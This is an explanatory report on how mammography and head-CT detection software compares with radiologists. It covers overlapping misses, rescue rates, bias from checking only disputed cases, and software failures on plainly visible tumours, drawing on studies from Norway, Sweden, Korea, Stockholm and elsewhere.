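| Total | 271 | 183 | 454 |

The rescue rate was 31%. If the software and the readers had missed cancers independently, they would have shared 85 misses, but they shared 145, or 1.7 times as many. The excess was smaller than in Rogaland, but it remained in a study that counted cancers whether or not a radiologist had flagged them on the mammogram. Some of the 145 probably left no sign on the mammogram, and the women were not an ordinary screening population.

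### What the Australian models were tested on

Jiang and colleagues seem at first to have measured the rescue rate directly. The 729 screen-detected cancers in their study were all in women whose previous mammogram two BreastScreen Australia radiologists had read as normal. Experienced radiologists reviewed those earlier images and classed about a quarter of the cancers as missed, meaning they had been visible but nobody had acted on them. After retraining on Australian images, the two models flagged 83.0% and 79.8% of the missed cancers, compared with 89.5% and 87.3% of the others.

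The paper concludes that adding the better model to double reading might catch more than 82% of the cancers that two radiologists now miss. That would follow if the models had analysed the earlier images, in which the radiologists missed the cancers, but the paper never states that they did. It describes training and testing the models on images in which radiologists had outlined a biopsy-confirmed cancer. These appear to be the later images, from the screening that found the cancer.

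The better model flagged about 89% of the cancers that reviewers could not see on the earlier images, even with the later pathology report. It is hard to believe that software could do this from images with no visible cancer, so the results also suggest that it was analyzing images taken two years later.

The 83% comes from later images, by which time the programme had found every one of these cancers, so it does not measure how many missed cancers the software would have caught. Cancers that radiologists had once overlooked were still slightly harder for the software at the next screening. This supports the idea that some cancers are hard for both, but the effect is modest. Small size did not fully explain it, since both models did better on cancers of 2 cm or less than on the missed ones.

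Difficulty in locating a cancer had a similar effect. The better model's sensitivity was 95.5% for cancers that two radiologists outlined almost identically and 90.8% for those where their outlines agreed poorly.

Both were research models with publicly available code, and the 729 cancers included no known interval cancers. The results may not apply to commercial tools or to cancers found between screenings.

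The Korean study *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* did run commercial-style detection software on earlier images. The software marked the right place in 27 of 34 cancers that reviewers classed as missed (79%), and in 18 of 33 that had shown only minimal signs (55%). These figures are closer to the true share of missed cancers that software could catch, although they cover only cancers that reviewers could see in hindsight. As in the Swiss study, the software did best on the misses that were easiest to see.

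### Which cancers each side misses

In a 2025 study in *Radiology*, a Korean team led by Ok Hee Woo examined the kinds of cancer that software misses. The team ran Lunit Insight, a commercial tool, on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers, and counted a cancer as missed if the tool failed to mark its precise location.

Yee's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* reports that the software missed 154 cancers, or 14%. It missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which have hormone receptors and often grow slowly, 14.5% of triple-negative cancers, and 9% of HER2-enriched cancers, which often have visible calcium deposits. The missed tumours were more often 2 cm or smaller, and the women who had them were younger. Reviewers attributed 56 of the misses to dense breast tissue. Another 22 cancers lay outside the area where breast tissue is normally found,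 12 appeared only as a distortion of the surrounding tissue, and 5 as faint calcifications.

Three radiologists who did not know what the software had missed judged 62% of its 154 missed cancers suspicious enough to act on. Sung Eun Song, one of the researchers, said in RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* that radiologists had also missed about a third of the 154. (RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, publishes the journal.) So both the software and radiologists missed roughly 50 cancers, and a radiologist had caught the other 100 or so. This split shows how often radiologists catch cancers the software misses, so it is not a rescue rate.

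Dense tissue hides cancers from both software and radiologists, but in Norway it hid more of them from the radiologists. In Rogaland, double reading found 94% of the cancers in the least dense breasts and 63% in the densest, while the software gave its top score to 79% and 81%, respectively. That would make the software a well-matched second reader, though the figures for the densest breasts come from only 94 cancers. Part of its advantage also comes from flagging more women. Bergan and colleagues found that it gave its top score to 13% of all examinations of the densest breasts and 7% of the least dense.

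It is less clear whether software and radiologists miss cancers of different sizes. Among their 26 disputed cancers, van Winkel and colleagues found that the software had missed smaller tumours than the radiologists had. Fourteen radiologists then reviewed all 26 without knowing which side had missed each one. They reported no visible lesion in 29% of their readings of the cancers the software had missed, compared with 16% for those a radiologist had missed. They reported suspicious calcifications about twice as often in the cancers a radiologist had missed. The researchers suggest that radiologists sometimes dismiss larger areas of calcification as harmless. But 10 of the 11 cancers that radiologists had missed came from a single centre, in Padua, and the 14 radiologists often disagreed about what they saw.

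Larger studies support half of this pattern. In both Norwegian reruns, invasive screen-detected cancers with low scores had a smaller median size than those with high scores (11 mm against 14 mm in Rogaland, and 10 mm against 13 mm in the ten-centre study). The idea that radiologists mainly overlook large cancers did not hold in Germany, where the software flagged 36 of the 39 invasive cancers of 1 cm or less and an average radiologist flagged 28. All nine invasive cancers that only the software found were a slow-growing luminal type, and four were purely lobular, a kind that often spreads through the tissue without forming a distinct lump. Of the 13 that the software missed, four were triple-negative. These numbers are too small for a hospital to safely tell its radiologists which cancers to leave to the software.

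### How the threshold changes the answer

Hovda and colleagues reported results at several thresholds, which show how the overlap changes as the software flags more women. The last column gives the shared misses expected if the software and the radiologists had missed cancers independently.

| Share of examinations flagged | Screen-detected cancers flagged | Interval cancers flagged | Shared misses | Expected if independent |
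|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.5% | 8.1% | 1,665 | 895 |
| 3% | 81.5% | 19.0% | 1,468 | 599 |
| 10% | 92.8% | 38.2% | 1,120 | 361 |
| 30% | 98.2% | 65.5% | 625 | 170 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 81.1% | 342 | 84 |

(The bottom two rows use a second score, which the tool produces to pick out normal examinations.)

As the software flags more women, the shared misses fall from 1,665 to 342, but the ratio of actual to expected misses rises from 1.9 to 4.1. At that point the software misses almost none of the cancers that radiologists find, so nearly all of its remaining misses are shared. A hospital that judged a tool by this ratio alone would choose the threshold that leaves the most cancers undetected. The rescue rate avoids this problem, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the share of women flagged.

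Results at the strictest threshold show that even a low rescue rate can be useful. The 1% of examinations that the software scored highest included 147 interval cancers, and neither radiologist had flagged 96 of them. Sending that 1% to the consensus meeting would have raised the share of examinations discussed there only from 8.8% to 9.2%. The rerun did not check whether the software had reacted to the right part of the breast, so it probably flagged some of the 96 because of something other than the cancer.

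The complaint that software misses what people miss is therefore partly true. In Norway, Australia and Korea, software did worse on cancers that radiologists had overlooked than on those they had found. But part of the gap in Norway comes from cancers that were not yet visible. Where researchers looked separately at visible cancers that radiologists had missed, the software flagged between half and four-fifths of them, depending on the tool and the threshold, so a clinician cannot assume that it will miss every cancer a radiologist misses.

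Different tools also miss different cancers. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two models on earlier mammograms from Norwegian women later diagnosed with cancer through screening. One model scored 43 women's images in the top tenth both four and two years before diagnosis. The other did so for 47 women, but only 29 women were in both groups.

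A correct flag does not guarantee an earlier diagnosis. Two years before diagnosis, each model had marked the right place in 35 women, yet radiologists who knew where the cancer would appear still judged 83% to 89% of those images to be normal or to show only non-specific changes. A radiologist who saw the same marks during screening would have had good reason to dismiss most of them. Recalling every woman with a top score would prevent such dismissals, but Koch and colleagues estimate that it would increase Norway's recalls to two to four times the current number.

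## Bleeding in the brain: what emergency scans show about shared misses

A missed bleed inside the skull can become dangerous within hours, whereas a cancer missed at screening may not be discovered for two years. Doctors who suspect a bleed, for example after a fall or a stroke, order a CT scan of the head, which combines X-rays from many angles into a stack of cross-sections. Fresh blood appears brighter than brain tissue. Detection software analyses the stack within minutes and flags the scan if it finds a suspicious area, which it usually marks with a coloured overlay.

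*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of a bleed's growth happens in the first 6 to 24 hours. A missed bleed can also lead to the wrong treatment. After doctors remove a clot that has caused a stroke, most patients need drugs that prevent new clots, and those drugs can make a bleed life-threatening. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (Endler, Ouaret and colleagues, 2026) tested software on scans from the two days after clot removal, when doctors check for bleeding before starting the drugs.

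The studies distinguish bleeds mainly by where the blood collects. A subdural bleed lies just beneath the brain's tough outer membrane. A subarachnoid bleed spreads through the fluid-filled space closer to the brain's surface. Other bleeds lie within the brain tissue.

### Three tools on the same scans

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on stored head scans of 3,902 patients at a Stockholm emergency hospital that did not use any of the tools at the time. An on-call radiologist, usually a resident (a doctor still training in the specialty), had read each scan first, and a fully qualified radiologist had read it again within a few days. If either had reported a possible bleed, or if any tool flagged one, a radiologist on the research team examined the images and referred doubtful cases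 to a neuroradiologist. This review covered 385 scans and confirmed 176 bleeds.

The first readers missed 24 of the 176. The second readers found 16 of those, and the other eight were found only because at least one tool flagged them. Most of the bleeds people missed were very small, shallow subdural ones over the upper surface of the brain.

| | Bleeds found, of 176 | First reader's misses found, of 24 (rescue rate) | Both readers' misses found, of 8 | False alarms |
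|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 108 (61%) | 3 or 6 (13% or 25%) | 2 or 3 | 105 |
| Tool B | 112 (64%) | 3 (13%) | 3 | 94 |
| Aidoc | 159 (90%) | 17 (71%) | 6 | 39 |
| Second reader | 168 (95%) | 16 (67%) | none | 17 |

(Only Aidoc's maker agreed to be named. The paper gives two sets of figures for tool A. The higher ones are probably right, because they match its significance tests and its statement that the tools together flagged all 24 misses.)

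Tool B would have caught 3 of the 24 bleeds that the first readers missed, and Aidoc would have caught 17. Even Aidoc did worse on the bleeds that the first readers had missed. It flagged 93% of the 152 bleeds they had found, but 71% of the 24 they had missed. Aidoc and the first readers shared seven misses, about three times the 2.3 expected if their misses were independent.

Aidoc found 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first readers missed, and the second readers found 16, but these were often different bleeds. Both found 11, only Aidoc found 6, only the second readers found 5, and neither found the remaining 2. If the hospital had replaced its second readers with Aidoc, it would have found six more of these bleeds but missed five others, whereas using both could have found 22.

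That comparison favors the software in one respect, because Järlevi and colleagues assumed that the first reader would accept every correct flag and dismiss every false one. They describe the result as an upper bound. But the comparison leaves out the software's main advantage, speed. A second reader who finds a bleed days later may have to call back a patient who has already gone home.

### The 3,517 scans that nobody rechecked

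On the other 3,517 scans, both radiologists had reported no bleed and none of the tools flagged one. The researchers accepted these results without looking at the images again. If both radiologists and all the tools had missed a bleed, the study counted that patient as free of bleeding. The study could discover a bleed that both radiologists had missed only if a tool flagged it, so every such bleed in the results had a flag from at least one tool.

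Statisticians have long warned about this problem. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) discusses "discrepant resolution", in which investigators compare two imperfect tests and check only the cases where they disagree. In its worked example, 51 of 220 people have a disease and a new test misses 7 of them, a sensitivity of 86%. An older test misses 6 of the same 7. Investigators who checked only the disagreements would not find those six, and would conclude that the new test had missed 1 case in 46, a sensitivity of 98%. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity from disagreements alone, and advises investigators to also check at least some of the results where the tests agree.

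The Stockholm researchers did better than this, because they checked every positive result and had five results for each scan, two from human readers and three from software tools. If they had compared only the first readers with Aidoc, and checked only the scans that one or both marked positive, they would have known about 169 bleeds and none of the seven shared misses. Aidoc's rescue rate would have appeared to be 17 out of 17. The second readers found five of the seven shared misses, and the other two tools found the remaining two.

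An earlier German study had the same weakness. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021) ran Aidoc on 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals and sent only the disagreements with the original reports to a neuroradiologist. The software had missed 33 bleeds that the reports mentioned, and the reports had missed 29 that the software flagged. This gives a rescue rate of 29 out of 29, but no other result was possible because the study could not count bleeds that both missed.

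Kundisch and colleagues argued that a neuroradiologist would almost never overturn a result on which the report and the software agreed. That is probably true of any single scan. In Stockholm, only about one in 500 of the scans that both the first reader and Aidoc called negative had a bleed. But those scans, seven in all, made up nearly a third of the first readers' misses.

The 3,517 unchecked scans could change the Stockholm results in the same way. If one in 500 contained a bleed, there would be seven more misses, and Aidoc's rescue rate would fall from 71% to 55% (17 of 31). If one in 100 did, the rate would fall to 29% (17 of 59). Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some bleeds, but mention only a marginal effect on specificity and on the reliability of a negative result. A few hidden bleeds would barely change those two figures, which are calculated from thousands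 of healthy patients, but would change the rescue rate much more because it is calculated from only 24 misses.

There may not be many undetected bleeds, since the second readers added five to the count and the other two tools added only two more. But two radiologists and three tools missed any that remain, so these are probably the hardest to see, and the drop in new finds is a poor guide to how many there are.

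Re-reading a random sample of the 3,517 scans would give a better estimate. The researchers could mix in scans with known bleeds so that the reviewers would not expect every scan to be normal. Finding two missed bleeds in a sample of 1,000 would suggest about seven in total. Finding none would still set an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of 33 bleeds among the 3,517 after 300 scans, or about 5 after 1,500 scans. Any missed bleeds in the sample would also show what kinds everyone had overlooked.

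Reviewers who look at the same images may overlook the same faint bleeds, so it helps to know what happened to the patient afterwards. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* (2023), two radiologists reviewed all 435 scans with access to the clinical record and final diagnosis. The software had missed 1 of 52 bleeds.

### Residents and other readers

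Residents read many emergency scans alone at night, so catching their misses is an obvious use for software. For *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran the detection software Aidoc silently for three months in a Geneva emergency department, where senior radiologists check the residents' reports. In their final reports, the senior radiologists identified a bleed on 331 of 2,153 scans. The residents had missed the bleed on 12 of those 331 scans, and Aidoc had missed it on 53.

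The software flagged 6 of the residents' 12 misses (50%), compared with 85% of the bleeds they had found. One of the flagged misses was a 12 mm bleed within the brain tissue. The six shared misses were four small subarachnoid bleeds and two thin subdural ones. If the residents and the software had failed independently, they would have shared about two misses. The software raised 101 false alarms, or about 17 for each missed bleed it flagged, while Aidoc raised about two for each in Stockholm.

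In the Geneva study, an experienced radiologist checked the software's flags and found no bleed that the senior radiologists had missed. But this check could not find bleeds that the software had also missed, and the study counted those scans as normal.

In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025) studied 682 patients with head injuries in Poitiers. Two experts reviewed every scan without seeing the results from the software, qER. At night, residents worked without qER and missed 3 of 21 bleeds, 2 of which qER flagged. This study has the soundest design of the group, but three misses are too few to show how often qER would catch bleeds that residents miss.

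Khoruzhaya and colleagues report a much more hopeful result from Moscow. Experts reviewed 3,409 scans that one of three Russian tools had analysed, and confirmed 1,101 bleeds. The radiologists had missed 12 and the software 45, with no misses in common. Khoruzhaya and colleagues call the misses completely complementary. But with so few misses, we would expect only about half a shared miss on average if the radiologists and the software erred independently, so finding none is unremarkable. The experts could also see the radiologists' reports and the software's results, which may have made them less likely to notice a bleed that neither mentioned. The radiologists had been free to consult the software, so the study doesn't show what they would have missed without it.

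Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tested a Siemens prototype on 2,960 scans in Würzburg. The software flagged 12 of the 15 bleeds that radiologists had missed. As in Berlin, a radiologist took a second look only where the report and the software disagreed. Bleeds that both missed would not have been counted, so the true share of missed bleeds that the software catches may be lower.

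| | Bleeds | Missed by radiologists | Of these, flagged by software | Rescue rate (95% confidence interval) | Shared misses | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Järlevi and colleagues (first readers, Aidoc) | 176 | 24 | 17 | 71% (49–87%) | 7 | 2.3 |
| Pedrini and colleagues | 331 | 12 | 6 | 50% (21–79%) | 6 | 1.9 |
| Tombach and colleagues | 314 | 15 | 12 | 80% (52–96%) | 3 | 1.0 |
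| Mabit and colleagues (nights) | 21 | 3 | 2 | 67% (9–99%) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Khoruzhaya and colleagues | 1,101 | 12 | 12 | 100% (74–100%) | 0 | 0.5 |

In four of the five studies, shared misses were about three times as common as chance would predict. No single study has enough misses to be convincing, and the confidence intervals are wide. But hidden bleeds could only add to the shared misses, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

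In Endler and colleagues' study of scans taken after clot removal, the software missed 8 of 197 scans with bleeding and the routine reports missed 16. The paper does not give the overlap, so the rescue rate, the share of the reports' misses that the software caught, could be anything from 50% to 100%. Both the software and the reports mostly missed subarachnoid bleeds and scattered pinpoint bleeds.

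### Which bleeds the software misses

Most of the software's 53 misses in Geneva were small bleeds, which are hard for people to spot too. Nineteen were fresh subdural bleeds 2 to 5 mm thick, mainly along the folds of membrane that divide the brain, and 15 were small subarachnoid bleeds. The software also did poorly on older subdural bleeds, because blood loses its brightness on CT as it ages. It flagged only two of eight chronic subdural bleeds. The residents found all eight, so readers have little need for the software's help with that kind of bleed.

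*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examined qER in Britain, at a company that reads urgent scans remotely for hospitals. Thirty radiologists audited a random sample of 1,315 scans and found 112 bleeds. The software had missed 16 of them, or 14.3%. Nine of the missed bleeds were subarachnoid, and eight of those were described as small or tiny. The auditors judged none of the 16 significant.

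The auditors also classed only 2 of the software's 96 correct flags as good catches of a subtle bleed, which suggests that the software mostly flagged bleeds that readers would have seen anyway. The audit could have measured shared misses, because its sample included scans that both the original reader and the software had called normal. But the paper compares the auditors only with the software and does not report what the original readers missed, so the rescue rate cannot be calculated. The auditors knew the software's result when they judged each scan, and several of the paper's authors worked for the software's maker.

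The bleeds missed in Poitiers were also mild. Ten of the 11 that the software missed were in the lowest severity category. The patient with the other bleed spent four days under observation and needed no operation.

The older Berlin study is less reassuring. Aidoc's 33 misses ranged from 1 to 18 mm, and 17 of them were at least 5 mm across. The reports' misses were generally smaller, with 20 of the 29 under 5 mm. They also tended to be in different places:

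| | Missed by software (33) | Missed by reports (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mm | 16 | 20 |
| 5 mm or more | 17 | 8 |
| Directly under the top of the skull | 16 | 7 |
| Beside the fold between the two halves of the brain | 3 | 9 |
| Within the brain tissue | 12 | 10 |

(The size of one bleed missed by the reports was not recorded, and the table leaves out the rarer locations.)

Kundisch and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a bleed's size or location and the chance that the software or the reports missed it, although the software looks like a useful complement to people, better at finding the small bleeds they overlook when tired. Of the reports' 29 misses, 25 happened outside normal working hours. The study left out bleeds that both missed, so the two columns look more different than the full sets of misses would.

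Finding some of these bleeds would have changed the patient's care. Clinicians reviewed the 29 bleeds that the reports had missed and concluded that 16 of the patients would normally have stayed under observation for one to three days. Five of the 16 were taking blood thinners, which doctors would have considered pausing. The clinicians did not attribute any deaths to the missed bleeds. The software had missed the bleed in 3 of the 29 patients with confirmed bleeding who died in hospital, but the paper does not establish that those bleeds caused the deaths.

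### Do the misses overlap less than in mammography?

The rescue rates for brain bleeds, mostly between 50% and 80%, are higher than the 40% for interval cancers in Rogaland and the 31% in the Korean study of breast cancer survivors. But the data do not show that the weaknesses of software and readers are more independent on head scans.

The Rogaland figure covers cancers missed in double reading, while most of the brain studies cover bleeds missed by one doctor, often a resident. The rescue rate for a single radiologist in Rogaland was about 53%. Interval cancers also include some that no mammogram could have shown, whereas the brain studies, with few exceptions, count only bleeds that someone saw on the scan itself. Software flagged between half and four-fifths of the visible cancers that radiologists had missed, about the same range as for bleeds.

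Shared misses are also about three times as common as expected by chance, both in Rogaland and in most of the brain studies. The five brain studies with a rescue rate include only 66 missed bleeds in total, compared with 305 interval cancers in Rogaland.

A fairer comparison would need something like a cancer registry for head scans. Hospitals could follow every patient whose scan both the reader and the software classified as normal, and look for a bleed on later scans or a return to hospital within a few weeks. Some of those bleeds would be new, so reviewers would have to recheck the first scan, as they do with interval cancers.

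## Plainly visible tumours that the software passed over

The second complaint is that the software misses tumours that people see easily, unlike the lesions in shared misses, which people find hard to see. For example, a radiologist opens a mammogram, sees a cancer at once, and notices that the software has given the examination a low score. The phrase "catastrophic miss" conflates how visible the lesion is with how much harm the miss does.

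How easily a tumour can be seen is a poor guide to the harm done by missing it, because a small tumour with an excellent prognosis can be obvious while an aggressive one leaves no sign on the mammogram. The harm also depends on whether people still read the image. If they do, they will almost certainly catch a plainly visible tumour, and the only effect of the software's miss may be that they trust it somewhat less.

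### Seven low-scoring cancers in Malmö

Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, ran Transpara 1.4.0 on the mammograms of 9,581 women screened in Malmö, Sweden, between 2012 and 2015 to find out how many examinations could safely go unread. Radiologists had found 68 cancers. The researchers treated scores of 1 to 5 as low. Examinations with these scores made up 53% of the total and included seven of the cancers (10%). No cancer scored 1 or 2.

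Three breast radiologists reviewed the seven tumours and judged six of them clearly visible. Six of the seven looked like spiculated masses, dense areas with spikes radiating from them, which are a classic sign of breast cancer.

The seven cancers varied much more in harm than in visibility. Three were low-grade tubular cancers of 7 mm or less, a type with an excellent prognosis. Another three measured 20 mm, but one of these left no visible sign in the breast, and radiologists had recalled that woman because of an enlarged lymph node. So only two of the seven were both large and clearly visible. One of the three large tumours was of the highest grade, but Zeng and colleagues do not identify which. The seventh was a ductal cancer of unknown size.

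The reviewers could see the pathology reports, which may have made the tumours seem more obvious. But radiologists had recalled these women during ordinary screening, so the judgement that the tumours were plainly visible does not rest on hindsight alone.

The same software gave high scores to 10 of 11 lobular cancers, a type that is sometimes hard to see on a mammogram, and to every cancer that appeared mainly as calcifications. Lång and colleagues could not explain why it gave low scores to spiculated masses. They noted that the maker had already moved on to version 1.6.0.

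### Later versions and other tools

As part of their Norwegian review, Koch and colleagues examined cancers that Transpara 1.7.0 had given low scores, which they defined as 1 to 7. Of the 949 screen-detected cancers in Rogaland, 26 had low scores, and four radiologists reviewed 24 of these on the programme's scale from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). Although the radiologists knew the diagnosis, they rated 19 of the cancers 1 or 2, meaning normal or probably benign. They rated four others 3 and one 4. Koch and colleagues count these five as visible and therefore as true misses by the software, but none was rated 5, so they were not especially obvious.

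Fourteen of the 24 scored 5 or lower, the cut-off in Malmö. That is 1.5% of the Norwegian cancers, compared with 10% of the Swedish ones. The newer software version is one likely reason for the difference. The women's ages may be another, since the Swedish study included women from the age of 40 and the Norwegian programme starts at 50. Six of the seven Swedish women had dense breasts, which are more common at younger ages.

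A larger count comes from Hovda and colleagues' analysis of a million Norwegian examinations with another tool, Vara 2.8. Of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers, 107 were among the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. Both radiologists had rated 12 of these 107 at 3 or higher at the original screening. These 12 are the best evidence of obvious misses, because the radiologists judged the images before anyone knew which women had cancer. The Malmö pattern did not recur, as 22% of the low-scoring invasive cancers were spiculated masses, compared with 47% of those in the top 3% of scores.

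| | Software | Examinations treated as low-scoring | Screen-detected cancers | With low scores | Of these, judged visible or suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues | Transpara 1.4.0 | Scores 1–5 | 68 | 7 | 6 (8.8% of all cancers) |
| Koch and colleagues | Transpara 1.7.0 | Scores 1–7 | 949 | 26 | 5 (0.5%) |
| Hovda and colleagues | Vara 2.8 | Lowest 70% | 5,977 | 107 | 12 (0.2%) |

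Results were less favourable for a third tool, Mia, in a silent run in South Birmingham. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen-Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Bradley and colleagues, 2024) compared it with double reading on 8,779 screenings in 2022. The software would have recalled 750 women and the readers recalled 416, yet the software missed 18 of 79 breast cancers (23%). The 79 seem to include two found only because the software flagged them. The missed cancers did not differ significantly from the others in appearance, site, size or pathology, so a radiologist could not have learned which kinds to watch for.

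Those 18 are not directly comparable with the cancers in the table. Mia gave a yes-or-no decision on recall, so a cancer just below its threshold counts as a miss, whereas the table includes only cancers that scored well below the usual threshold for a flag. Readers recalled the women, which shows that they could detect the cancers, but not that the cancers were plain to see. Radiologists who ran a commercial tool silently at another English screening service concluded that it was "not currently of sufficient accuracy" for the national programme, according to Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*.

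Radiologists also miss plainly visible tumours. In the study by van Winkel and colleagues, 14 radiologists reviewed the 26 disputed cancers. They called the lesion very visible in 26% of their readings of cancers that a radiologist had missed, and in 17% of their readings of cancers that the software had missed. The sample is small, but the results do not support the idea that only software misses obvious tumours.

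### How often a department would meet one

The Norwegian review allows a rough estimate. BreastScreen Norway found cancer in 0.56% of examinations over its first two decades. A department that screens 25,000 women a year at that rate finds 140 cancers. If the software passes over a visible tumour in 5 out of every 949, the department will meet about 0.7 such cases a year, or one every 16 months:

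25,000 × 0.0056 × 5/949 ≈ 0.74

The chance of at least one such case in any given year is about 52%. If eight radiologists shared the double reading equally, each would read one only about once in five years, although colleagues would probably talk about the others.

This estimate assumes that the department uses the same version of the software and sees a similar mix of women and cancers. It also assumes that the readers catch every plainly visible tumour, since the count includes only cancers found at screening. Because the count is only five, chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from one case in four years to nearly two a year. The estimate is probably low in one respect, because the reviewers did not examine the 43 cancers that scored 8 or 9. Some of those may have been obvious too, and a hospital that flags only scores of 10 would count them as misses.

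The definition of "obvious" matters even more. If it means that both radiologists were suspicious at the original screening, the results for Vara suggest about 0.3 cases a year. If it means any missed cancer that radiologists would have acted on, the Korean study of Lunit's tool suggests about 12. But radiologists can have reason to act on a lesion that isn't obvious, and that study also counted a cancer as missed when the software marked the wrong place.

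### Why software fails on what people find easy

The developers may have given the software too few examples of a certain kind of lesion. This probably does not explain the missed spiculated masses in Malmö, because such masses are common. The clearest example of such a shortage comes from older tools for finding nodules, small round growths, on lung CT scans.

Lung CAD tools routinely missed nodules larger than 10 mm, which are more likely than small ones to be cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Large-nodule lung CAD shows high accuracy*, Bram van Ginneken, an image analysis researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, told a 2014 conference that this happened because developers had mostly trained the tools on collections that contained only small nodules.

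Software could also miss a large nodule at an earlier step. Such software first outlines the lungs, then picks out candidate spots inside the outline, and finally decides which candidates to mark. If a tumour is attached to the chest wall, the software may classify it as part of the wall and leave it outside the outline. The later steps then don't examine the tumour, even if a person can see it easily.

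Concentrating on small nodules made some sense. When the tool is a second reader, the radiologist will usually see the large ones, so the tool can miss them without much harm, like tool B in the reliability model. Van Ginneken warned that the same weakness would be "devastating" if the software read the scan first.

AuntMinnie's *CAD finds most lung cancers undetected on CT* describes a 2016 test of four computer-aided detection tools on 50 lung cancers. Radiologists had missed all 50 at one screening and found them at a later one, when their average size had grown from 4.8 mm to 11.4 mm. On the earlier scans, the tools detected 56% to 70% of these missed cancers. On the later scans, where radiologists had found every cancer, the tools missed 18% to 26%. Each tool missed three to six cancers on the later scans that it had detected when they were smaller. Three of the four tools did better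 on cancers of 3 to 6 mm than on larger ones.

Van Ginneken's group built a separate tool for large nodules. It redrew the outline of the lungs to include growths attached to the wall, which raised sensitivity from 86% to more than 95%, and used several methods to pick out candidates of different sizes. The group tested it on 208 nodules larger than 10 mm that four radiologists had all marked. It found 199 (96%) at 7.5 false alarms per scan, but at one false alarm per scan it found 176 (85%) and missed 32.

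The new tool also discarded candidates smaller than 268 mm³ or larger than 33,524 mm³, which are the volumes of spheres about 8 mm and 40 mm in diameter. Van Ginneken suggested combining its results with those of other tools, which would cover the small nodules, but a tumour wider than 40 mm might still go unmarked. David Yankelevitz, one of the researchers who tested the four tools, was more cautious and recommended that radiologists keep using such software only as a second reader.

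Sometimes radiologists can spot a tumour easily because they have information that the software lacks. They compare a new mammogram with earlier ones, so a harmless-looking spot attracts attention if it wasn't there two years ago. The software in the Norwegian study had analysed only the current images. Of the 24 cancers it gave low scores, 14 were new since the previous screening and 5 were areas that had become more prominent. Koch and colleagues think these changes probably explain why radiologists recalled women whose images did not look suspicious on their own. Some newer products may do better. The *Vara* entry in Grand Challenge's product register, which relies on the maker's information, lists earlier images among the tool's inputs, but this does not establish how many such cancers the tool now catches.

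The software may also never receive a usable image. One of the 26 low-scoring cancers in Norway was in a breast for which the software had produced no score, and the researchers left it out of the review. Vara 2.8 could process only examinations with exactly four images. In the British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an old coding error ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women (29%) never reached the software. It did not read another 1,260 examinations because they met its exclusion criteria. In Australia, Waugh and colleagues could not obtain a score for 296 of 7,829 women, and five of those 296 had cancer.

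A subtler fault arises when the images differ from those the developers used to set the threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a live technical trial of Google's mammography software at 12 British sites. The scores had shifted from those in the earlier rerun, so the researchers had to reset the threshold.

Developers can address some of these faults by adding large nodules to the training set or earlier mammograms to the input, and hospitals can address others by checking that every examination has produced a score. These measures do not help with cases like the Malmö masses, where the software gave a low score to a common kind of tumour in a good image.

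### Letting the software decide only when it is confident

If nobody can predict which obvious tumours the software will miss, it might still help to have radiologists read the cases where its result is uncertain. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University tested this on 41,469 Dutch screening examinations. Their software gave each examination a probability of cancer and a measure of how uncertain that probability was. Two radiologists read the images as usual if the uncertainty was high; otherwise, the software's result alone determined whether the woman was recalled.

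The researchers set both thresholds on half of the examinations and tested the plan on the other half:

| | Hybrid plan | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 61.9% | 100% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.7 | 23.9 |

*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the software working alone would have needed 52.8 recalls per 1,000 to find about as many cancers as double reading. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. Because the study reran the software on existing images, it cannot show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the uncertain cases.

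The plan does catch some obvious misses. In one example, a 63-year-old woman had an invasive cancer, and both radiologists had rated her mammogram as suspicious. The software would have dismissed the mammogram, but its uncertainty was 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, so the plan would have sent the images to radiologists.

It cannot catch a confident miss, and the reason lies in how the software measures uncertainty. The best of the eight measures that the researchers tried was the entropy of the probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the formula is:

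H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

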